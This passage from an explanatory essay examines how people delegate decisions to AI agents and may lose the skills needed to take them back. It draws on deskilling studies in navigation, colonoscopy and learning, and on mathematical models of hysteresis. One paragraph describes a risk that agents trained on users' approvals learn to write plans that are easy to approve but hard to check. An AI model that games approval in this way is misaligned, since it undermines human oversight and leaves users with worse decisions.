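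The labels may be unreliable. The team adjusted each question until Claude's labels matched their own, but they checked this on only ten public conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that some outside researchers' questions worked on public conversations but gave misleading categories on real ones. The sample also probably understates how much people delegate, because it leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude acts most independently.

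Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In these sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Expertise seems to have helped people hand over more of the execution, though it may also have allowed them to keep the planning.

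### What agents can now do

How much work can shift to agents depends partly on how long a task they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

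The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation he tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

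These are largely software tasks, and if a model succeeds only half the time, someone still has to check which attempts worked. Models are also improving at work that is hard to score, but they are less capable there. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Ruth's choice of a present is more like that task than like fixing a bug.

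Anthropic has handed a good deal of its own work to Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. In an outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

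The models got much better during the six months in which the figure rose from 1 to 26 per cent, so the rise doesn't establish that people won't take back decisions they have delegated.

At Anthropic, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change once took eight hours to write and two to review. If Claude writes it in minutes, the job still takes just over two hours, nearly all of it review. Engineers' time is now the scarce resource, and the obvious way to save it is to let Claude review the code too.

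## Loss of skill through reliance on tools

An engineer who lets Claude write the code, and later review it as well, may eventually lose the ability to do either. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" when people have a tool or another person do mental work they would otherwise do themselves. Writing a shopping list counts, and so does nearly everything Ruth's agent does for her. Offloading usually makes the immediate task easier, but people may do worse once the tool is gone, which would make delegated decisions harder to take back.

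Discussions of this worry often run together five effects that have different consequences.

| Effect | How it might happen to Ruth | What she would need in order to take the decision back |
|---|---|---|
| Not storing a fact | She doesn't know which funds she owns | To look it up |
| Never learning a skill | She couldn't compare funds before she had an agent, and she still can't | To learn from scratch |
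| Losing a skill | She used to plan a week's meals in ten minutes, and now it takes an hour | To practise again |
| Giving up sooner | She reads one page of a fee sheet and asks the agent for the answer | Patience |
| Losing the judgement needed to supervise | She approves a bad fund because she can't tell that it is bad | To notice that something is wrong |

Deskilling is the decline of an ability that someone no longer practises, so strictly speaking, only the meal planning is an example of it. Several of the best-known experiments on AI and skill measured one of the other effects.

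### Facts people expect to find again

In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. People who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more of it than those who believed the computer would save it. In another experiment, people were better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement.

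Later attempts to repeat Sparrow's work had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments, including one of Sparrow's in which hard trivia questions had seemed to make people think of computers, and did not find that effect. But that experiment tested what comes to mind when people are stumped, not whether they forget what a computer has saved. Schooler and Storm (2021) tested the forgetting directly and found it when people had reason to think the saving was reliable. This makes sense, since relying on an unreliable computer risks losing the information. It also suggests that people will remember less of what they give to agents as agents become more dependable.

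This is the easiest of the five effects to reverse. If Ruth forgets which funds she owns, she can find out in a minute, as long as the bank still shows her.

### Satellite navigation

Drivers who follow spoken directions learn less about the route. In an experiment described in *Smartphones and Cognition*, Burnett and Lee had experienced drivers cross a virtual neighbourhood. Half could first study a map for as long as they liked. The others saw it for 20 seconds and then followed turn-by-turn instructions. The guided drivers learned less about the area, though this may be partly because the first group had spent more time with the map. Like Sparrow's typists, the guided drivers had failed to store information, but they might have learned the next route well without the instructions.

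Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked whether years of using satellite navigation make people worse at finding their way without it. They tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. In one test, participants explored a virtual maze with twelve paths, arranged in pairs, and learned which paths had objects at the end. They could learn either where each object lay among the surrounding landmarks or a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids". The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that the rules failed but knowledge of the layout still worked.

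Drivers who had spent more hours using satellite navigation did slightly worse. The correlation with their score on the first of these trials was −0.22, so differences in use account for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Heavier users also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of a second maze.

People who get lost easily have the most reason to use satellite navigation, so poor navigation might cause heavy use. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that the heavier users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings predicted performance poorly in the same study. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but made more mistakes after the researchers rearranged the pairs. People with weak spatial memory could therefore have relied on satellite navigation without rating themselves as bad navigators.

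Thirteen of the drivers returned for testing about three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime tended to show a steeper decline in map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. Comparing people with their earlier selves is a better test because it removes differences that were there at the start. Still, 13 people is very few, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn that the correlations could be spurious. Across both parts of the study, they reported 55 correlations between navigation habits and performance, of which 16 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Heavier use of satellite navigation is probably associated with weaker spatial memory, but whether it causes the weakness is much less certain.

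### Doctors working without their AI

The most striking evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it arrived.

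The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. Given the size of the samples, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per patient didn't change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

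AI may not fully explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The two periods involved different patients, although the fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired doctors may miss more.

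A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

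| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31 per cent, so the trial is evidence against a loss that large but does not rule out a smaller one.

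Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may therefore have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something. If that explanation is right, they had a lapse of attention that would pass once they stopped using AI altogether, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants to take a decision back. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The trial would also have missed any decline in spotting growths smaller than 5 millimetres.

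*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI in diagnosis up to August 2026 and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy, where the best study showing a loss of skill and the best study showing none differ in country, software, measure and timing.

### Skills people never learn

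The evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, covering about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. Some students practised with a plain chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, some with a tutor that used the same model but had instructions designed to protect learning, and some with neither.

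The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, which would turn an average mark of 60 into about 50. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm. Students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", so their high practice scores were a poor measure of what they had learned.

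These students passed up a chance to learn mathematics rather than losing any they already knew, and the comparison with the tutor suggests that the tool's design determined whether they learned. Ruth's agent is closer to the plain chatbot, because she wants the shopping done and didn't ask to be taught how to do it.

Adults at work can also learn less when they rely on AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent gap, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks.

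The developers used the assistant in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers into six groups. The four people who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Since the developers chose their own approach, the people who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

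Another four developers began by asking a question or two and ended by handing over all of the coding. This looks like a small-scale delegation ratchet. But they may just have found that the assistant was good, or felt pressed for time, since they had been told to finish as fast as possible.

### Giving up sooner

People who still have a skill may stop bothering to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 for most of a roughly 15-minute session. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for wrong answers.

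| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The group with AI therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both effects appeared again in the reading experiment, which had a smaller sample.

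In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people given AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as those who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may come from other differences between them.

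Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, so this can't be a decline of skill in the usual sense. People with AI had less practice during the session, and some of them seem to have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change how long people think a task ought to take. Working alone then feels slower than it used to, which makes the AI more attractive next time. This would be a delegation ratchet that needs no loss of skill. It is still a conjecture, because the experiments ended after one session and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted even until the next day. The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay was the same whatever they did. Ruth has more reason to finish reading a fee sheet, because it concerns her own savings, although it is probably more tedious than the fractions were.

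### Judgement and the ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's version of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An operator who has to take over is also out of practice, just when something unusual has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. More reliable automation fails less often, which leaves the operator less prepared when it does fail. Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand have the same difficulty.

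Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. They supervised it well because of skills that their successors would never acquire. A successful first decade is therefore weak evidence that an arrangement will keep working. Ruth remembers what choosing a doctor involved, but someone who gets an agent at eighteen may never have chosen a doctor themselves.

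Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper without new data. They argue that agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, and ask for permission so often that users start approving without looking. They also argue that users get less practice at the work itself, and so become worse at judging it.

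AI agents add a problem that the operators of 1983 didn't have. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing such plans, whether or not the plans are good. The agents' plans would then become easier to approve and harder to check, though no one wanted this.

If Ruth used to question one fund in five and now questions one in fifty, her judgement may have declined, or the agent may have improved and need less checking. To tell the two apart, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. If Ruth approved a planted fund with an absurd fee, she would learn that her approval was no longer much of a check.

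Shen and Tamkin's experiment offers some direct evidence on this point. The gap between their two groups was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), a skill developers need to catch an AI's mistakes. Those who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided. This shows that those who used AI hadn't acquired the judgement to supervise code written with Trio, but no experiment has shown whether experienced programmers lose such judgement by supervising agents for years.

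Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise a long series of actions as it unfolds. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is hard, but weaker support for the claim that people get steadily worse at it. For that claim they rely on short experiments, the Polish colonoscopy study and users' own reports.

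Ruth also has more time than Bainbridge's operators. If a chemical plant overheats, someone has to act within minutes, but Ruth can usually leave her savings where they are for a month while she reads about funds. For her, the main danger is that she won't notice when she ought to step in.

### How much the loss matters

Most of these studies were short. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour and Shen and Tamkin's about an hour, and the Polish study compared periods of three months. The effects could build up over years of use or fade as people learn when to do things themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to settle. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover millions of people and show how they use the skills they have, but reveal little about whether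 they are gaining new ones.

The strongest experiments also concern people who failed to learn a skill. This matters for the argument about taking decisions back, because someone who has had an agent since he was eighteen may be dependent on it without becoming more so, like the man who never learned to drive. Without the agent, he might have learned to manage his savings by doing it. Ruth's case is a clearer example of a ratchet if she could once manage her savings and now can't, but the evidence for that kind of loss comes from the disputed work on colonoscopy and a group of 13 drivers.

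People can also learn from AI and keep what they learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, though the study used existing records and covered only six doctors. The inexperienced Norwegians did not clearly keep their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite two other studies in which AI improved people's writing or data analysis, but the improvement disappeared when they stopped using it. Those people ended up roughly where they began, so the AI did not work as training, but it also did not make it harder for them to go back to working alone.

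Some skills may not be worth keeping. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, imagined someone responding to the Polish result with "who cares if more cancer is identified". Rough arithmetic offers some support for this response. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gains 8.1 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, it finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the AI in at least 43 per cent of examinations. The Polish centres used it in 53 per cent.

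The calculation depends heavily on how much the AI helps. Pedersen and colleagues cite studies of everyday practice in which AI made no difference to experienced doctors, and a clinic with such doctors would lose skill and gain nothing. The same expert also gave the opposing view that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody could supervise it.

Ruth's agent is almost always on, so if it plans good meals and she never wants to plan them again, she loses nothing by forgetting how. But some skills are useful beyond the task. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can add fractions, but a child who never learns to add them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, an adult who can't read a fee sheet may be unable to judge a mortgage or tell whether a new agent is better than the old one.

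How hard it is to take a decision back also depends on how quickly people can recover the lost skill. People might relearn meal planning in two weeks, while relearning how to judge investments could take years. Of these researchers, only Pedersen and colleagues followed people for months after they no longer had the AI, and the doctors they studied had no measurable loss of skill to recover from.

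## Mathematical models of skill loss and return

No study has followed people for years as they lost a skill to AI and then tried to get it back, but in 2026 several researchers used equations to work out what would happen under simple assumptions about how people learn, forget and choose. In their models, lost skill can keep people delegating even when working alone would eventually serve them better. How often this happens depends heavily on how fast people relearn and how far ahead they look.

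### One person and one skill

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, the computer scientists Huang and Vishnoi model a person who faces many similar tasks. Suppose Ruth regularly makes decisions about her savings and delegates a share *d* of them to her agent. Her skill at making them alone is *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent's skill, *a*, stays fixed. A decision made with skill *s* falls short of the ideal by (1 − *s*)², so a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and a skill of 0.8 a loss of 0.04.

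Ruth's skill changes at the rate

*s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − *k·d·s*]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. Ruth learns only from the decisions she makes herself, and she learns more from each one when she has more left to learn. The second term represents forgetting, which increases with the share of decisions she delegates and with her current skill. The decay strength, *k*, sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning. The factor in front keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

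The share she delegates changes at the rate

*r·d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

The term in square brackets is Ruth's loss minus the agent's. She delegates more when the agent does better than she does and less when it does worse, and *r* sets how quickly she reacts.

Suppose first that Ruth always delegates the same share. Her skill settles where learning and forgetting balance, at

*s* = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + *k·d*)

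With a decay strength of 2, a person who delegates a third of her decisions ends up with a skill of 0.5, and one who delegates half ends up with 0.33. She reaches the same level whether she starts as a near-beginner or close to an expert. Delegating reduces the skill she ends up with, but she would regain skill if she later delegated less.

Suppose she can now adjust the share she delegates as she goes, and that she and the agent both start with a skill of 0.5. If she delegates 30 per cent of her decisions at first, the learning term is 0.35 and the forgetting term is 0.30, so her skill rises above the agent's. She then delegates less and gets more practice, until she delegates nothing and has full skill. If she starts at 40 per cent instead, the learning term is 0.30 and the forgetting term is 0.40, so her skill falls below the agent's. She then delegates more, until she delegates everything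 and has no skill.

Between these starting points, at exactly one third, learning and forgetting cancel out and neither Ruth nor the agent is better. This balance is a saddle point, so called because it resembles the middle of a mountain pass, where a small push can send a ball down into either valley. In general, it lies where Ruth's skill equals the agent's and her delegation level is

*d* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *k·a*)

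For *k* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, this gives 0.5/1.5, or one third.

A boundary line through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this line is unique and never slopes down as skill increases. A beginner can therefore end up with no skill after delegating only a little, while an expert would have to delegate much more.

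Most people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted to delegate only part of the work, but the model has no stable outcome in which Ruth does this, partly because all its tasks are alike. Real savings decisions vary, and Ruth might sensibly keep the ones she is good at.

### Why a better agent can leave more people without skill

If the agent's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the saddle moves to a delegation level of 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30 per cent would have reached full skill with the weaker agent but now ends up with none.

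Huang and Vishnoi prove that this holds generally. A better agent makes delegating more attractive at every level of skill, so the person practises less and has no more skill at any later time than she would have had with a worse agent. Any starting point that leads to low skill with a weak agent therefore also leads to it with a stronger one. They also show that for anyone who delegates at all, some imperfect agent is good enough to lead to low skill. An agent that seems better than it is has the same effect, because people decide how much to delegate based on how good they believe it is.

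However, a better agent also makes low skill less harmful. Someone who delegates everything gets the agent's results, so her loss is 0.25 with the weaker agent and 0.04 with the stronger one. Delegating everything is worse than never using AI only under the model's assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect.

Ruth might also take a long time to notice that she would have done better alone. In the model, delegating can improve results at first, but the advantage always disappears by the time she would have overtaken the agent by practicing on her own. Starting from a skill of 0.4, she would take about seven times as long to overtake the agent with a skill of 0.8 as the one with 0.5. The better agent could therefore seem to help her for much longer.

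### Returning when everyone has lost the skill

People also learn from one another whether AI is worth using. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a population in which each person works either with or without AI. Working with AI gives everyone the same benefit, *b*, while working without it gives each person a benefit equal to their skill, *s*. Skill rises towards 1 at the rate 0.2(1 − *s*) when people work without AI and falls towards 0 at the rate 0.2*s* when they use it.

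From time to time, each person looks at someone chosen at random and may copy that person's way of working. The chance is one half if both earn the same, and higher if the other person earns more. If people reconsider about once a week, which Lambiotte suggests for illustration, skills take roughly five weeks to adapt. The fraction of people using AI, *x*, then changes at the rate

0.8·*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*)

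where *m* is the average skill of the people who still work without AI. In a population of experts *m* is 1, so AI spreads only if its benefit exceeds 1, meaning that it does better work than an expert.

When the benefit drops below 1 again, people don't go back to working alone right away, because they have lost the skill that would make it worthwhile. If everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, and one person stops, Lambiotte calls her a holdout. Her skill after *t* weeks is 1 − *e*^(−0.2*t*), which is 0.18 after one week, 0.33 after two and 0.63 after five. Until her skill exceeds *b*, she earns less than the people around her, and in any week she may copy one of them and go back to AI.

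Holdouts multiply if each one wins over more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, exceeds *b*. The average is easy to work out if earnings barely influence whom people copy. A holdout then lasts two weeks on average, because she gives up at a rate of one half per week, and her average skill is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29

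At the default settings, where earnings matter more, the least skilled holdouts give up soonest and the average rises to 0.32. A population of experts therefore adopts AI only when the benefit exceeds 1, but a population without skill stops using it only when the benefit falls below about 0.32.

This lower threshold depends on relearning speed, which determines how skilled holdouts become before they give up. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. The speed at which they lose skill doesn't affect it, since everyone in this population has already lost all their skill. But faster loss makes it easier for a population to get into this state. When the benefit is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the population tips towards universal AI use once 71 per cent of people use AI if skills fade slowly, but at 48 per cent if they fade four times as fast.

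### Hysteresis and the cost of leaving

For any benefit between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts keeps working without AI, while a population without skill keeps using it. Whether a population uses AI therefore depends on its history. This is hysteresis, in which removing a cause does not undo its effect.

A switching cost, in economics, is what people must give up or spend to leave an arrangement. It usually comes from past investment in equipment or training. In Lambiotte's model, people give up nothing to start using AI. The switching cost arises only when they stop, because they work poorly while they relearn, and it grows with the time they have used AI. The table applies his equations to an expert who takes up AI with a benefit of 0.6 and later stops. The last column shows what she gives up, measured in weeks of an expert's earnings.

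| Weeks using AI | Skill left | Weeks before working alone pays as well as AI | Earnings given up by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Long enough to lose all skill | 0 | 4.6 | 1.17 |

This is a precise version of the premise that taking a decision back costs more than handing it over did. After two weeks, she can take it back at no cost and earns more as soon as she does. If she waits longer, the cost rises quickly and then levels off, because nobody can lose more skill than they have.

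A temporary increase in the benefit of using AI can therefore cause lasting reliance on it. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte started with a population that mostly worked without AI, with the benefit set at 0.6. He raised the benefit to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 weeks, the population always went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 17 weeks, people always stayed with AI, because those who tried working alone were by then too unskilled to do better. If skills faded at a quarter of the speed, the increase had to last about 37 weeks to have this effect.

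Each time people in these simulations reconsidered how to work, there was a 2 per cent chance that they would choose at random. Such choices could represent curiosity, or an agent that is briefly out of service. They make it easier to switch in either direction, so people take up AI when the benefit exceeds 0.82 and go back when it falls below 0.48. The range between these values, where people's choice depends on how they worked before, is still wide.

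Average skill alone doesn't determine whether a population goes back to working without AI. Lambiotte compared populations that started with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. In some, everyone eventually stopped using AI, while in others everyone came to use it. The populations that stopped had more of their skill among the people working without AI, whom others could see doing well. Skill among AI users helped less, because much of it faded before they tried to stop.

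### Crowding and persistence

AI-assisted work may lose value as more people use AI, because their results become alike. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes this crowding effect by reducing the benefit of AI from *b* to *b* − *c·x*, where *x* is the share of people using AI and *c* measures how much originality matters. The reduction is largest when nearly everyone uses AI, so it encourages people to return to working without it. In Lambiotte's version, crowding adds *c* to the return threshold. With *c* = 0.3, people go back when the benefit falls below 0.62 instead of 0.32. If *c* exceeds about 0.68, hysteresis disappears, and for some values of *b* the population settles into a stable mixture of people who use AI and people who don't.

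Developers who make AI output more varied also weaken the pressure to return that crowding creates. In one example from Frigerio and colleagues, reducing *c* from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changes when people first take up AI. Crowding matters more for novelists and advertisers than for Ruth, whose milk is no worse if her neighbours' agents buy the same brand.

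If people stick with one way of working for longer, those who work without AI have time to become good at it, and others can see the benefit. Frigerio and colleagues first calculated the range of benefits over which two outcomes are stable by treating everyone as having the average skill, and got 0.33 to 0.92. When they tracked each person's skill and let it adapt about as quickly as people changed their way of working, the range shrank to 0.79 to 0.96. Returning to work without AI is then much easier, but the population divides into skilled people who work without AI and unskilled people who depend on it.

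The size of this gap depends on how long people stick with a choice compared with how fast unused skill fades. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months. If the half-life is two months and people typically stick with a choice for three months, the gap is about half the full range of skill by their formula.

Someone who stops using AI gets the worst results in the first few weeks. One two-month attempt therefore achieves more than eight one-week attempts, at least if she goes back to AI after each short attempt and forgets what she relearned.

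### What foresight would change

People in both models respond to present results. Ruth compares her current performance with the agent's, and the people in Lambiotte's model look at what others earn now. None of them considers that a bad month could lead to years of better work.

Huang and Vishnoi represent foresight by adding a penalty to each delegated task, as if Ruth took into account the practice she was missing. This has the same effect as making the agent less skilled. With an agent of skill 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 raises its apparent loss from 0.04 to 0.25, the loss of an agent of skill 0.5. The saddle moves back from a delegation level of 0.11 to one third. There are still two outcomes, but fewer people end up without skill. A large enough penalty would make the agent look worse than having no skill at all, and then everyone would return.

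A fixed charge is a rough substitute for planning, because a person who looked ahead would weigh the total loss from leaving against the total gain. In Lambiotte's model, someone with no skill left and an AI benefit of 0.6 earns less for the first 4.6 weeks after she stops using AI, and more than before from then on. She makes up the loss about eleven weeks after stopping. Anyone who looked three months ahead would therefore stop using AI, even if her neighbours had not.

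Looking ahead would help less if the skill took longer to recover or had less advantage over the AI. If relearning took five years instead of five weeks, she would break even after about eleven years. If it took five weeks but the AI's benefit were 0.9, she would break even after about 50 weeks. Hysteresis can therefore persist even when people look ahead, but mainly when skills are slow to relearn or barely better than the AI. In such cases, staying with AI may be the right choice, particularly for someone who is 75.

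Some people look this far ahead, such as wives who learn more about the family's money as widowhood approaches. Researchers could test whether AI users do too by telling some of them how long relearning takes and what they would gain, then comparing how many stop using the AI with how many stop among those who weren't told.

### What happens if some skill remains

In the basic versions of both models, someone who delegates everything for long enough loses all her skill. This is doubtful for many abilities. Ruth, for example, will probably never forget what interest is.

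Huang and Vishnoi also solve their model with a floor below which skill does not decay. With a floor of 0.3 and an agent of skill 0.5, the saddle rises from a delegation level of 33 per cent to 56 per cent, so Ruth can safely delegate much more. If the floor exceeds the agent's skill, someone who starts above it always outperforms the agent and eventually takes everything back. But a floor offers less protection as agents improve. With an agent of skill 0.8, the same floor puts the saddle at only 17 per cent.

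A floor also makes it easier for a population to return, because holdouts start with some skill. If people always keep half their skill, the simple calculation for a holdout gives an average of 0.64 instead of 0.29, so people would go back at a much higher benefit. Frigerio and colleagues' formula implies that a floor can eliminate hysteresis. A floor of about 0.47 is enough when crowding is 0.25 and skills adapt as fast as people change their behavior.

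The models differ more in how people relearn. In Lambiotte's, people with no skill improve fastest because they have the most left to learn. In Huang and Vishnoi's, people need some skill to build more, so someone with exactly none would never recover, even if the agent disappeared. Park, Kim and Han (2026) make a similar assumption in *The enrichment paradox* but let people restart from a very low level of skill. They conclude that recovery from complete dependence would take about 100 times as long as ordinary learning.

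Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If someone with no skill stops using AI entirely, each bit of skill she regains speeds up the rest, and she gets halfway back in about 4.6 times the ordinary learning time, compared with about 0.7 times in Lambiotte's model. The difference is large enough to determine whether most people would think regaining the skill is worth the effort. To find out which model is more accurate, researchers would have to take AI away from people who have used it for years and test them every week or so as they practise.

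### Fitting the models to data

Neither Huang and Vishnoi nor Lambiotte fitted their models to data, so thresholds such as 0.32 are not estimates for any real population. The two-outcome pattern is more robust than these numbers. Huang and Vishnoi found it again after changing how the model measures mistakes, giving people two skills instead of one, and letting them learn something from the AI's work. For several of these changes, they relied partly or wholly on simulations. Lambiotte also found the pattern under other rules for whom people copy.

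The pattern weakens if AI works better for people who already have the skill. In one of Lambiotte's examples, with some crowding and random choice, the range with two stable outcomes is 0.24 wide when AI helps everyone equally, but only 0.05 wide when the user's skill adds substantially to the result. For example, if skilled programmers get much more out of a coding agent, losing skill also makes the agent less useful to them.

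Park and colleagues tried to fit a model to one result each from students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots, choosing a forgetting rate to match each result. As they acknowledge, this left no data to test the model with. They also treated a correlation between using satellite navigation and poorer memory as a decline of about 30 per cent, though a correlation does not measure how much skill anyone lost.

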